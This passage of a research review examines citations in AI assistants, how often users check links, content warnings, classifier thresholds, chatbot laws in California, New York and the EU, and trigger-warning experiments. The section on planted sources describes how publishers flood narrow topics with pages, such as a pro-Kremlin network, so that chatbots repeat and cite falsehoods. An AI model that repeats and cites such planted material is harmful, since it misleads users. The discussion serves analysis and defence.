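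Finally, audits go out of date quickly, and the newest models in any of them date from the spring of 2026. Because the questions, definitions and judges changed from year to year, readers can't tell from the figures whether citations have improved or got worse. The EBU's comparison with the BBC's earlier round is more useful because the method was similar, and it found some improvement but still many errors.

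### When the source itself is wrong

A system can score perfectly on links, relevance and support while repeating a falsehood from the page it cites. Searching can also make answers less accurate. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same prompts with and without web access. An AI judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers slightly lower for factual accuracy with search (3.29 out of 5) than without it (3.41), although the other three models did better with search.

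Part of the risk comes from the sites that assistants draw on. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results, but did not appear in Claude's. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. A Reddit post may be a bad source on how much of a drug to take, even if it describes well what taking it is like.

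Assistants tended to cite sites that ranked higher on a list of the web's most popular domains than the rest of their search results did. Amani and colleagues interpret this as a preference for authoritative sources, but popularity is a weak indicator of reliability, particularly in medicine.

Accurate citations may also together give a misleading picture. In *DeepTRACE*, 55% to 95% of the research agents' answers to debate questions presented only one side. Every link in such an answer could still support the claim it is attached to. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes a similar problem in chatbots that get facts right but lack context and judgement, and so subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

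#### Sources planted for assistants

Some publishers deliberately try to get false claims into AI answers. An assistant usually reads only a few results per query, an average of 5 for DeepSeek and 14 for ChatGPT in the donated conversations. So someone who publishes many pages on a narrow subject that reliable sites have ignored may supply most of what the assistant finds. This can work even if no person reads the pages, as long as they appear in the search results.

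In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was publishing huge numbers of pro-Kremlin falsehoods on sites that few people visited. Leading chatbots repeated some of these claims when NewsGuard asked about them, and several linked to the network's articles as sources.

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that chatbots were still citing Russian propaganda in July 2026. These citations do not prove that anyone planted the material for AI systems, because a search can also return propaganda written for people.

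Blocking an unreliable outlet's own site may not keep its articles out of a chatbot's answers, since other sites can republish them. The Tow Center found an example involving a legitimate publisher. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages.

The charity could instead restrict its assistant to a list of approved sources, such as national prescribing guidelines. This would keep out planted pages and Reddit posts, and it would be practical because the charity covers few subjects. Someone would still have to remove outdated guidelines, and the assistant would have to decline questions the sources did not cover. A general-purpose assistant cannot use such a short list.

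## Do people check the links, and do links earn trust that answers do not deserve?

A reader who never opens a link gets no direct protection from it, however good the source. The link may still make that reader trust the answer more, because an answer with sources looks better researched than one without. If the answer is wrong, that added trust could do harm.

### How often people open a source

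Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its search pages, with links to some of their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

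The true click rate for links in summaries could be a little higher. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries and collected at most three links from each, so it would have missed a click on a fourth link or on one that Google had since dropped. The gap between 8% and 15% could also arise because questions and long queries trigger more summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They found that the gap remained after they allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they do not claim that the summaries caused it.

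A later experiment shows that Google's AI summaries do reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Chrome users and gave some of them a browser extension that hid the summaries and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it opened an average of 0.38 outside pages, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. In a later article on the experiment, they report that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.38 pages, people opened a cited source about three times in every hundred searches with a summary. The lost visits to ordinary results matter too, because someone who opens one may notice an error in the summary.

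Readers of *The Washington Post* were more willing to open cited articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 37,561 people who searched the newspaper's site in late 2024. Some saw an AI answer, with up to five cited articles, above the usual results. This raised the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points, while clicks on the usual results fell by 21 points. People who search a newspaper's archive probably want to read articles, so many of these clicks may not have been attempts to check the answer.

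A missing click is also hard to interpret, because someone looking up a film's running time may have no reason to doubt the answer. But people open few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates evaluate answers from nine AI assistants, without drawing their attention to the references. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, and about 12% were clicked. Another 10% or so received at most a hover. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway, including those from systems with weaker references. With only 12 students, the exact rates are unreliable.

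### What people write back to an assistant

Browsing records show where people went, but not whether they questioned what they read. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for questioning in 489,283 pairs of messages, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from two collections of real conversations, one that users shared publicly and one that they agreed to contribute. An AI model sorted the users' replies. If an assistant says that applications close on Friday according to an official notice, a user who asks where the notice says so is checking the answer, one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging it, and one who carries on counts as accepting it.

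In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. This is far above the click rates, but it measures a different behavior from clicking links. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the system that may have made the mistake. Many challenges presumably came from users who already knew the answer was wrong or had tried the advice and seen it fail.

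Questioning varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 70% of answers or more in the tenth with the most questioning. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because users soon find out when a command is faulty.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Part of this gap comes from how the collections store conversations. Perplexity, for example, normally gives sources, but only 0.5% of its stored answers contain an address. The program that detected appeals to authority was also right only about two-thirds of the time. Even so, users evidently see many claims that appeal to an authority without linking to a source.

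Users were more likely to check or challenge answers that included a web address than those that did not. This is some evidence against the idea that links simply make people less careful, but users may get more links when they ask about disputed topics, where they would question the answers anyway.

These records don't include clicks on sources or searches made elsewhere, so a user who opened the source and found that it supported the answer looks the same as one who never considered checking. A user who found a mistake and left is missing from the data, because the study includes only users who sent another message. One reviewer confirmed about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed. The 28.7% is therefore a rate of visible questioning, and the rate of successful checking could be much higher or lower.

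### Trust in answers with random citations

Measuring how links affect a reader's judgement requires varying the links while keeping the rest of the answer the same. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with 303 participants. Each asked ten questions of their own choice and received answers from GPT-4, cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. In some groups the citations led to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and in others they led to random pages left over from earlier participants' questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

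Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.268.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. The evidence is weak, because their estimates put trust only 0.126 points higher with random citations than with none. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

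The 0.268 drop in trust for random citations is oddly large. Participants saw only small numerals and had to move the mouse over one to see the web address, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. In the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. If the drop came only from the answers that people checked, their trust in those answers would have had to fall by more than two and a half points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, about half a point below cited answers in general, and people who had discovered a random citation did not trust later answers less. The 0.268 probably reflects differences between the groups of people as much as the citations, and the 0.394 might too.

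Most participants did not check the citations, so they could not have told good ones from useless ones. Those who did check reported lower trust, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

The experiment measured only stated trust. Nobody established which answers were correct, so the results cannot show whether citations led anyone to accept an error.

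### Accepting wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, directly measured how often people accepted wrong answers. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves.

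| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links on their own raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten points. When there was also an explanation, links cut agreement with wrong answers by about six points. Even with links, more than two-thirds of participants accepted the wrong answer. Participants were also more confident in their final answers when they had seen links, although some of that confidence came from people who had correctly rejected Theta's answer.

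The acceptance rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

Participants opened at least one link for about a quarter of the answers that had them. Again, a few people did most of the checking. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. People who choose to check may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link in these cases still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant. They may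 have skimmed the page or failed to find the right line.

Contradictions also helped some readers doubt wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the three self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, however, those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

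### When links help readers catch errors

One position is that links help readers catch mistakes, and the other is that they work as a sign of authority whether or not they support the claim. The experiments give some support to both. The positions are compatible, because a link can make most readers trust an answer slightly more while letting a few discover that the answer is wrong. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible to them, and others wrote that they had rejected an answer because the source contradicted it.

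Which effect is stronger depends first on the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages, and they expect that broken or useless links would not help and might make a bad answer look better. Everyday links are often worse. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified Misguidance* that 30.6% of citations distorted their sources. Neither experiment tested whether people accept more wrong answers when the links fail to support those answers, which is the case that matters most to the second position.

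A daughter deciding how much warfarin to give her mother has far more reason to open a guideline than someone answering trivia for a flat fee of $3.75. But neither experiment varied the stakes, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research uses general-knowledge questions instead of the personal ones that people bring to chatbots. People may check much more when their health is at risk, though a worried person may also be more easily reassured by a hospital's name beside an answer.

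Expertise helps people notice that an answer is doubtful and understand the source. A pharmacist might do both with a prescribing guideline, but the daughter may do neither, and for her the link is mostly a sign that somebody qualified agrees. This is plausible but unproven, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which few people had any expertise.

Participants who opened a link spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, about twice as long as those who did not (1.08 minutes). Few people will spend an extra minute checking each claim in an answer that took seconds to read, especially if the source is a forty-page document. Showing the supporting passage beside the claim would save much of this time.

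### Making a check cheaper

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document: the full document, the passages that a simple keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer, and a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the claim.

People who saw the passages judged the answers faster than those with the full document, and about as well. People who saw the model's explanations also decided quickly, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse. This is a serious problem for designs that mark each claim as "supported" or "unsupported", because a reader can accept the label as uncritically as the answer. A developer can still use automatic checks to remove bad claims before anyone sees them. If the interface shows the result as a label, it should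 also show the passage behind it.

A passage shown on its own, like a GopherCite quotation, may leave out an exception in the next sentence. For the question about the elderly mother, the charity's assistant should show the lines on the usual dose and also those on kidney disease, which a keyword search for "warfarin dose" might miss.

Previews that appear when a user hovers over a citation are already common. Ouyang and Narechania found them in seven of the nine assistants, and the students in their study used the previews more often than they clicked the links. A preview that shows only a web address, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, can reveal that a source is irrelevant, but not whether a relevant source supports the claim.

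Designers could also remove the explanation and give only a short answer with links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this produced the most correct final answers when Theta was wrong (31.8%, compared with 23.1% when there was also an explanation), but fewer when Theta was right (73.4%, compared with 79.9%). If these rates held for other systems, removing the explanation would help only when an assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, readers would reach the correct answer in about 74% of cases with the explanation and 69% without it. Removing explanations is therefore a poor general rule, though a developer might consider it for subjects on which a model often fails.

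Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and highlighting contradictions in the text, but they tested neither idea. Agarwal and Sen's results give some reason to think that placement matters. Google's summaries measurably reduced clicks only when they appeared above all the ordinary results. Google decides where each summary goes, so differences between the searches may account for part of this. In the survey after the experiment, people whose extension had removed the summaries were as satisfied with Google as those who had used the ordinary version, so moving the summaries down would probably not bother many users.

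## When does an AI system warn its users, and about what?

A source link helps only readers who open it. A warning takes less effort, because readers only have to notice it and decide whether to continue. AI products display many notices that people loosely call warnings, but most of them are not about distressing material.

### Five kinds of notice

| Notice | What it tells the user | Example | Where it appears |
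|---|---|---|---|
| Content warning | The material may be distressing or unsuitable | Apple's optional Sensitive Content Warning blurs photos and videos that its software judges to contain nudity | Before the material |
| Accuracy disclaimer | The answer may be wrong | ChatGPT has a line under the message box about its mistakes | Permanently on the page |
| Not-human notice | The user is talking to a machine | In 2024 Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced a revised notice for every chat | Permanently in the chat |
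| Crisis referral | Help is available | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct US users who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line | Within the answer |
| Break reminder | The session has gone on for a long time | In 2025 OpenAI added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions | During the conversation |

Accuracy disclaimers and notices that the user is talking to an AI are simple to build because they can stay on the page whatever the conversation is about. Break reminders are also simple, since they depend only on elapsed time. But a permanent accuracy disclaimer doesn't help readers identify which answers to doubt, because it looks the same beside a list of foods that contain iron as beside a warfarin dose for someone with kidney disease.

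Content warnings and crisis referrals are harder because the system has to recognise when they are needed, and the same words may call for either. A content warning makes sense when a father asks the charity's assistant why some teenagers harm themselves, but a girl who writes that she has started cutting herself needs a crisis referral.

### Show, warn or block

Software can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. A classifier scores the text, and the designers set two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the system shows an answer that scores 0.2 unchanged, puts a warning before one that scores 0.7, and blocks one that scores 0.95.

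Checking the request is quick, and the warning can appear before the model writes anything. But a harmless request may lead to a distressing answer, such as when someone asks what happened to a great-grandfather's regiment. Checking the answer catches such cases but takes longer. Many assistants display text as the model writes it, so the system must either delay the text until the classifier has processed enough of it or risk showing the warning after the most distressing part.

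A single score can also lead a system to block the wrong material. This kind of classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how much harm it could do. A nurse's guide to treating self-harm wounds might score 0.95 because its subject is unmistakable, while a veiled encouragement to self-harm scores 0.6. The system would then block the guide and only warn about the encouragement. Microsoft's filters sort content by severity to make this distinction. Designers can also use separate classifiers, one for subjects that call for a warning and another for material they never want to show.

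A keyword list is a poor substitute for a classifier in detecting suicidal ideation, because it can flag "This homework is killing me" and miss "I don't want to be here any more". California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and the law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filtering will not be enough. However, the phrase appears in the section on annual reports, so it may apply only to how companies count cases, not how they detect them.

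### How a good classifier produces mostly undeserved warnings

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's outputs are sensitive, and that its classifier is right 95% of the time about sensitive outputs and 95% of the time about harmless ones. In 10,000 outputs:

- 100 are sensitive. The classifier flags 95 of them and misses 5.
- 9,900 are harmless. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495.
- Users therefore see 590 warnings, of which 95 are deserved, or about 16%.

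Precision is low here because sensitive outputs are rare, just as unwanted documents are rare in training data. It would be much higher for an assistant that often deals with sensitive subjects. If a fifth of the charity's outputs were sensitive, about 83% of the same classifier's warnings would be correct.

Designers can raise the threshold to reduce warnings on harmless outputs, but the system then misses more of the sensitive ones. How many more depends on how the scores are spread. The figures in the table hold if the scores of harmless and sensitive outputs follow bell curves of the same width. The threshold rises from one row to the next by half a standard deviation, a measure of that width.

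| Threshold | Warnings per 10,000 outputs | Deserved warnings | Share deserved | Sensitive outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,346 | 98 | 7% | 2 |
| As in the example | 590 | 95 | 16% | 5 |
| Higher | 245 | 87 | 36% | 13 |
| Highest | 114 | 74 | 65% | 26 |

For about two-thirds of the warnings to be justified, the designers would have to let a quarter of the sensitive outputs through without a warning. Moving the threshold cannot improve this trade-off, though a better classifier would.

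The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Showing a crisis line number needlessly is a small annoyance, but missing a cry for help may be catastrophic, so it makes sense to set the threshold for referrals low. An unnecessary content warning takes a moment to read, although people who see many of them may stop paying attention. Blocking a harmless answer deprives the user of something useful, which is a reason to set that threshold high.

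The example also depends on everyone agreeing about which outputs are sensitive. A description of a stillbirth may be routine for a midwife and unbearable for someone who has just lost a baby. Without information about the reader, no classifier can label it correctly for both.

### Warning instead of refusing

The case for a warning rather than a refusal is that it keeps lawful and useful material available and lets readers choose whether to see it. People have good reasons to ask about genocide, sexual abuse or eating disorders, and some ask because they have experienced them. An assistant that refused would treat historians, survivors and worried parents as unable to decide what to read.

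The error rates strengthen this argument. If the system in the example blocked everything it flagged, it would withhold 495 harmless answers to stop 95 sensitive ones, and the reader may have wanted many of those 95. These mistakes might also affect some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues examined a word filter that removed harmless pages about gay people from a training collection, and readers had no way to recover them. A mistaken warning on the same pages would have been insulting, but people could still have read them.

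One objection to warnings is that they move responsibility from the company to the reader. The company designed the system and can test it on thousands of cases, while the reader has only a one-line notice and has to guess what content follows. That reader may be 14, or awake at three in the morning and already distressed. A company could also use warnings as an excuse not to fix a harmful product, arguing that anyone who complained had chosen to continue.

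Defenders of warnings can reply that readers should decide for themselves when they are able to and the main risk is their own distress. When the danger is to other people, as with instructions for altering a virus, a warning would protect nobody, so a system should block the instructions. A warning also does not have to replace other safeguards. A company can warn adults about a frank account of self-harm and still be responsible for making sure that the account does not encourage it.

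The reply is convincing for adults who ask about a difficult subject. It is much weaker for children and people in crisis, whom an assistant often cannot recognise. A developer who relies on warnings therefore has to find a way to identify these users or give everyone the stricter treatment.

### What the law requires

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have required AI companies to tell users certain things, but as of December 2026, none of the laws in the table requires a warning before a distressing answer.

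| Law | Duties about sensitive content | Duties of disclosure | Duties about time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users to crisis services; for known minors, take measures against sexually explicit material | Not-human notice; notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Break reminder for known minors every three hours |
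| New York, companion law of 2025 | Detect suicidal expressions and refer users to crisis services | Not-human notice at the start and every three hours | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None | Notice that one is dealing with AI; marking of synthetic content; notices about some other uses | None |

#### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and some video-game characters and voice assistants. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong expect the same definition in a newer California law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The charity's assistant would probably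 fall outside that definition if it only answered questions and kept no memory of earlier visits.

California requires the not-human notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, except that known minors must always receive it. The law firm Skadden points out in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) that the statute does not explain how to apply this test, and that companies may prefer to give the notice anyway because users can sue. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) has no such condition. It requires the notice for every user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. The notice does not have to suggest a break.

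Both states forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicide and self-harm. New York's *Prohibitions and requirements* (State Senate, 2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, followed by a referral to a service such as 988. The referral depends on what users write about themselves, so the father who asks about teenagers would not receive one.

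California's wording goes further and calls for a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm "content". Read literally, this could cover even a careful explanation for a worried parent, although the legislators presumably meant content that encourages suicide or self-harm. SB 243 comes closest to requiring a content warning where it makes every companion platform disclose that such chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. However, that notice covers the whole product and doesn't identify which conversations might be a problem.

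Other states have made similar choices. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 such laws passed by the start of September required AI disclosure and crisis referrals. Nine do not take effect until 2027.

#### From notices to limits for children

For children, both states are moving beyond notices. California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide, in September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. From then on, companies must determine users' ages or apply the main protections for children to everyone. The text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day that only a parent can change. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and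 banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break, and replaces them with usage reminders and periodic AI notices. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027 and the replacements in July. If so, California law won't require break reminders for children in the first half of that year, though companies may well keep theirs.

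The new law bars chatbots from encouraging children to self-harm or discouraging them from taking breaks, among other things, but it still allows companies to provide age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

In October 2026, New York's governor signed a second companion law, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company that breaks it could have to pay damages or shut the chatbot down. Legislators in both states have largely accepted, at least for children, the objection that a notice relies too much on the reader.

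New York may also require accuracy disclaimers. In March 2026, its legislature passed a bill that would make generative AI systems display a conspicuous notice that their outputs may be inaccurate, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision at the end of July, according to EP's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill* (2026), and would take effect 90 days after signing.

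#### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, explains that companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The charity's assistant would come under this rule in Europe even if it were not a companion, because the rule also covers ordinary customer-service chatbots.

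Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Readers see a warning only if a program finds the mark and displays a notice. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), generative systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* sets out the other duties in Article 50, which concern deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

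These duties all concern the origin of the material or the kind of system in use. A graphic account of a massacre needs no warning under Article 50, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act address one kind of sensitive material, but with a ban rather than a warning. FEDIL notes that they prohibit AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented, with a transitional period that ended on 2 December.

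## Do warnings change what people feel, believe and do?

The new chatbot laws rely heavily on notices, but a notice protects people only if it changes how they feel or what they do. Psychologists have tested content warnings many times, mostly with human-made films, photographs and texts. There is much less evidence on accuracy disclaimers.

### Twelve experiments on trigger warnings

A trigger warning is a content warning aimed especially at people whose past experiences may make the material painful. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled the experiments on such warnings in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. They narrowed 407 search results to 12 studies, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by suicide-prevention researchers. They counted only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with people's past, which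 excluded film age ratings and similar notices. Most of the studies took a single session, in which researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, and measured everyone's reactions straight away.

The table gives each effect as *d*, a standard way of comparing two groups:

d = (average with a warning − average without one) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

| Outcome | Studies | Effect (d) | Confidence interval |
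|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. The effects come from Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, which summarises a January 2022 version of the meta-analysis. The published version covers studies up to March 2022, so its figures may differ slightly.

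If anxiety scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that the average person who had read a warning was more anxious beforehand than about two-thirds of those who had not. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be slight or fairly large. Warnings had almost no effect on distress afterwards, and the interval for that estimate is narrow enough to rule out a benefit that most people would notice.

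The effect of warnings on avoidance is less clear. Bridgland and colleagues concluded that warnings either don't change whether people look at the material or, in some circumstances, make them more likely to look. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* mentions one such case, in which people choosing between articles tended to pick those with warnings.

Boyle et al. (2025), in *To warn or not to warn?*, read the same evidence more favourably. They suggest that anxiety beforehand could be a sign that a warning is working, because it gives students time to manage their reactions. They cite an experiment in which people who received a warning expected to feel worse but then felt less bad. However, the pooled results of nine studies showed no such relief. Boyle et al. also object that the experiments are far removed from a classroom, because they test individuals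 who read or watch a single extract. This objection is reasonable for universities but weaker for AI assistants, which people often use alone.

Of the 144 effect sizes that Bridgland and colleagues analysed, 142 came from samples that included trauma survivors. They point this out in an article for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate in universities, to answer another objection, that warnings are meant for survivors and a study of the general public would miss their benefit. The 12 studies had more than 7,000 participants. A mixed sample could still hide a benefit for a few people, but some of the studies tested survivors alone. According to The Mental Elf, the larger gaps are that the participants were mainly Western adults and that nobody measured what happens to people who see distressing material and warnings for months.

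### Do people look behind the blur?

Instagram covers some distressing pictures with a blur and a short warning, which users can tap to remove. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022) found that 80% to 85% of participants either said they would uncover such a picture or did so when given the choice. People with more severe symptoms of depression and other disorders were no more likely to leave it covered. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) used a series of covered pictures instead of one. Many participants kept uncovering them, and their vulnerability again made no apparent difference.

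*A nervous wait* (2023) describes three experiments that also measured emotions. In the first, 263 people spent five minutes with an imitation Instagram feed in which a screen covered every unpleasant picture. On average, they uncovered 70.7% of these pictures. About half uncovered every one, and about one in twenty uncovered none. The researchers had already excluded 34 people who thought the task required them to look, so obedience is unlikely to explain much of the result.

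The screens kept 29% of the pictures out of sight, since participants would have seen all of them otherwise. A platform might consider that worthwhile, even though screens do not deter most people, as is usually concluded. The finding about vulnerable people weakens the case for screens more. Screens are supposed to help vulnerable people in particular avoid distress, but the experiments showed no sign that these users avoid more pictures than anyone else.

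The second experiment tested the screens alone. About half of the 203 participants saw warning screens and the rest saw plain grey masks, and neither group could uncover anything. Anxiety rose among those who saw the warnings (*d* = 0.39, comparing the same people before and after) and hardly changed among those who saw grey masks (0.02). In the third experiment, all 220 participants saw the same unpleasant pictures, but half saw a warning screen first. Anxiety rose sharply and by a similar amount in both groups. The data were about six times as likely if warnings made no difference to the rise as if they did. For negative mood in general, the data were only about twice as likely if warnings made no difference, and those who saw warnings reacted slightly worse.

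People seem to behave much the same outside the laboratory. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the trigger warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the material. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The diaries do not show what participants would have done without a warning, and they rely on participants noticing and recording warnings.

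### General and specific warnings

Most participants in the diary study said they had looked out of curiosity. Bridgland, who led the study, thinks vague warnings encourage this. People who see a label such as "TW" know that something disturbing follows but not what, so they look to find out.

*Beyond the blur* (Simister, 2024) tested the curiosity explanation by changing how much the screen revealed. People uncovered pictures most often when the screen had its usual vague wording, and least often when it described the content. Few other explanations for the failure of warnings have direct experimental support. A description may also help each person recognise content they do not want to see.

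However, in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), detailed descriptions made people more anxious, while brief descriptions made them no more anxious than screens without a description. In a second experiment with a single screen, most people uncovered the picture whether or not they had read a brief description, and it upset both groups about equally. Brief descriptions may therefore reduce how often people look, but they do not make the picture less upsetting for those who do.

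A study using a violent film gave a different result for detailed warnings. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes how researchers divided 143 adults into three groups. One group read a warning that described the violence and possible reactions, such as anxiety or unwanted memories. Another read only that the film might be distressing, and the third saw an ordinary age restriction. All three groups then watched the 12-minute film and kept a diary for three days.

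The groups felt similarly anxious before and after the film. But in the following days, people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one, and felt less able to cope with such memories. The researchers suspect that an unspecified threat makes people watch more closely for danger, which makes the scenes easier to recall, but they did not test this directly.

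Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) conclude in a conference abstract covering this work, *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, that warnings are "most beneficial" when they specify both the content and the likely reactions. The results Setionago describes support a narrower claim, that the detailed warning did better than the vague one. People who saw only an age restriction did not have the extra memories either. The groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the result also needs repeating.

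The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on long warnings, perhaps because one used pictures and measured anxiety immediately, while the other used a film and followed people for days. Both indicate that a vague warning is a poor choice. Interview participants in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, who are among the people such warnings are meant for, also emphasised that a warning has to mention self-harm or suicide to be effective.

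For the father who asks the charity's assistant why some teenagers harm themselves, the warning "This answer discusses cutting and the feelings behind it" would be better than "Sensitive content". An assistant can write a different warning for each answer, which may be harder for a platform with millions of uploaded photographs. But the model could misdescribe its answer or put too much detail in the warning. Designers could avoid this by writing a short description in advance for each subject their classifier recognises.

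#### Help with coping

A warning usually tells people that they may become upset but not what to do about it. In Simister's experiment, participants felt less distress after unpleasant pictures when the screens included instructions to distract themselves or to think about the picture in a less upsetting way. Few other changes to warnings have reduced distress in experiments.

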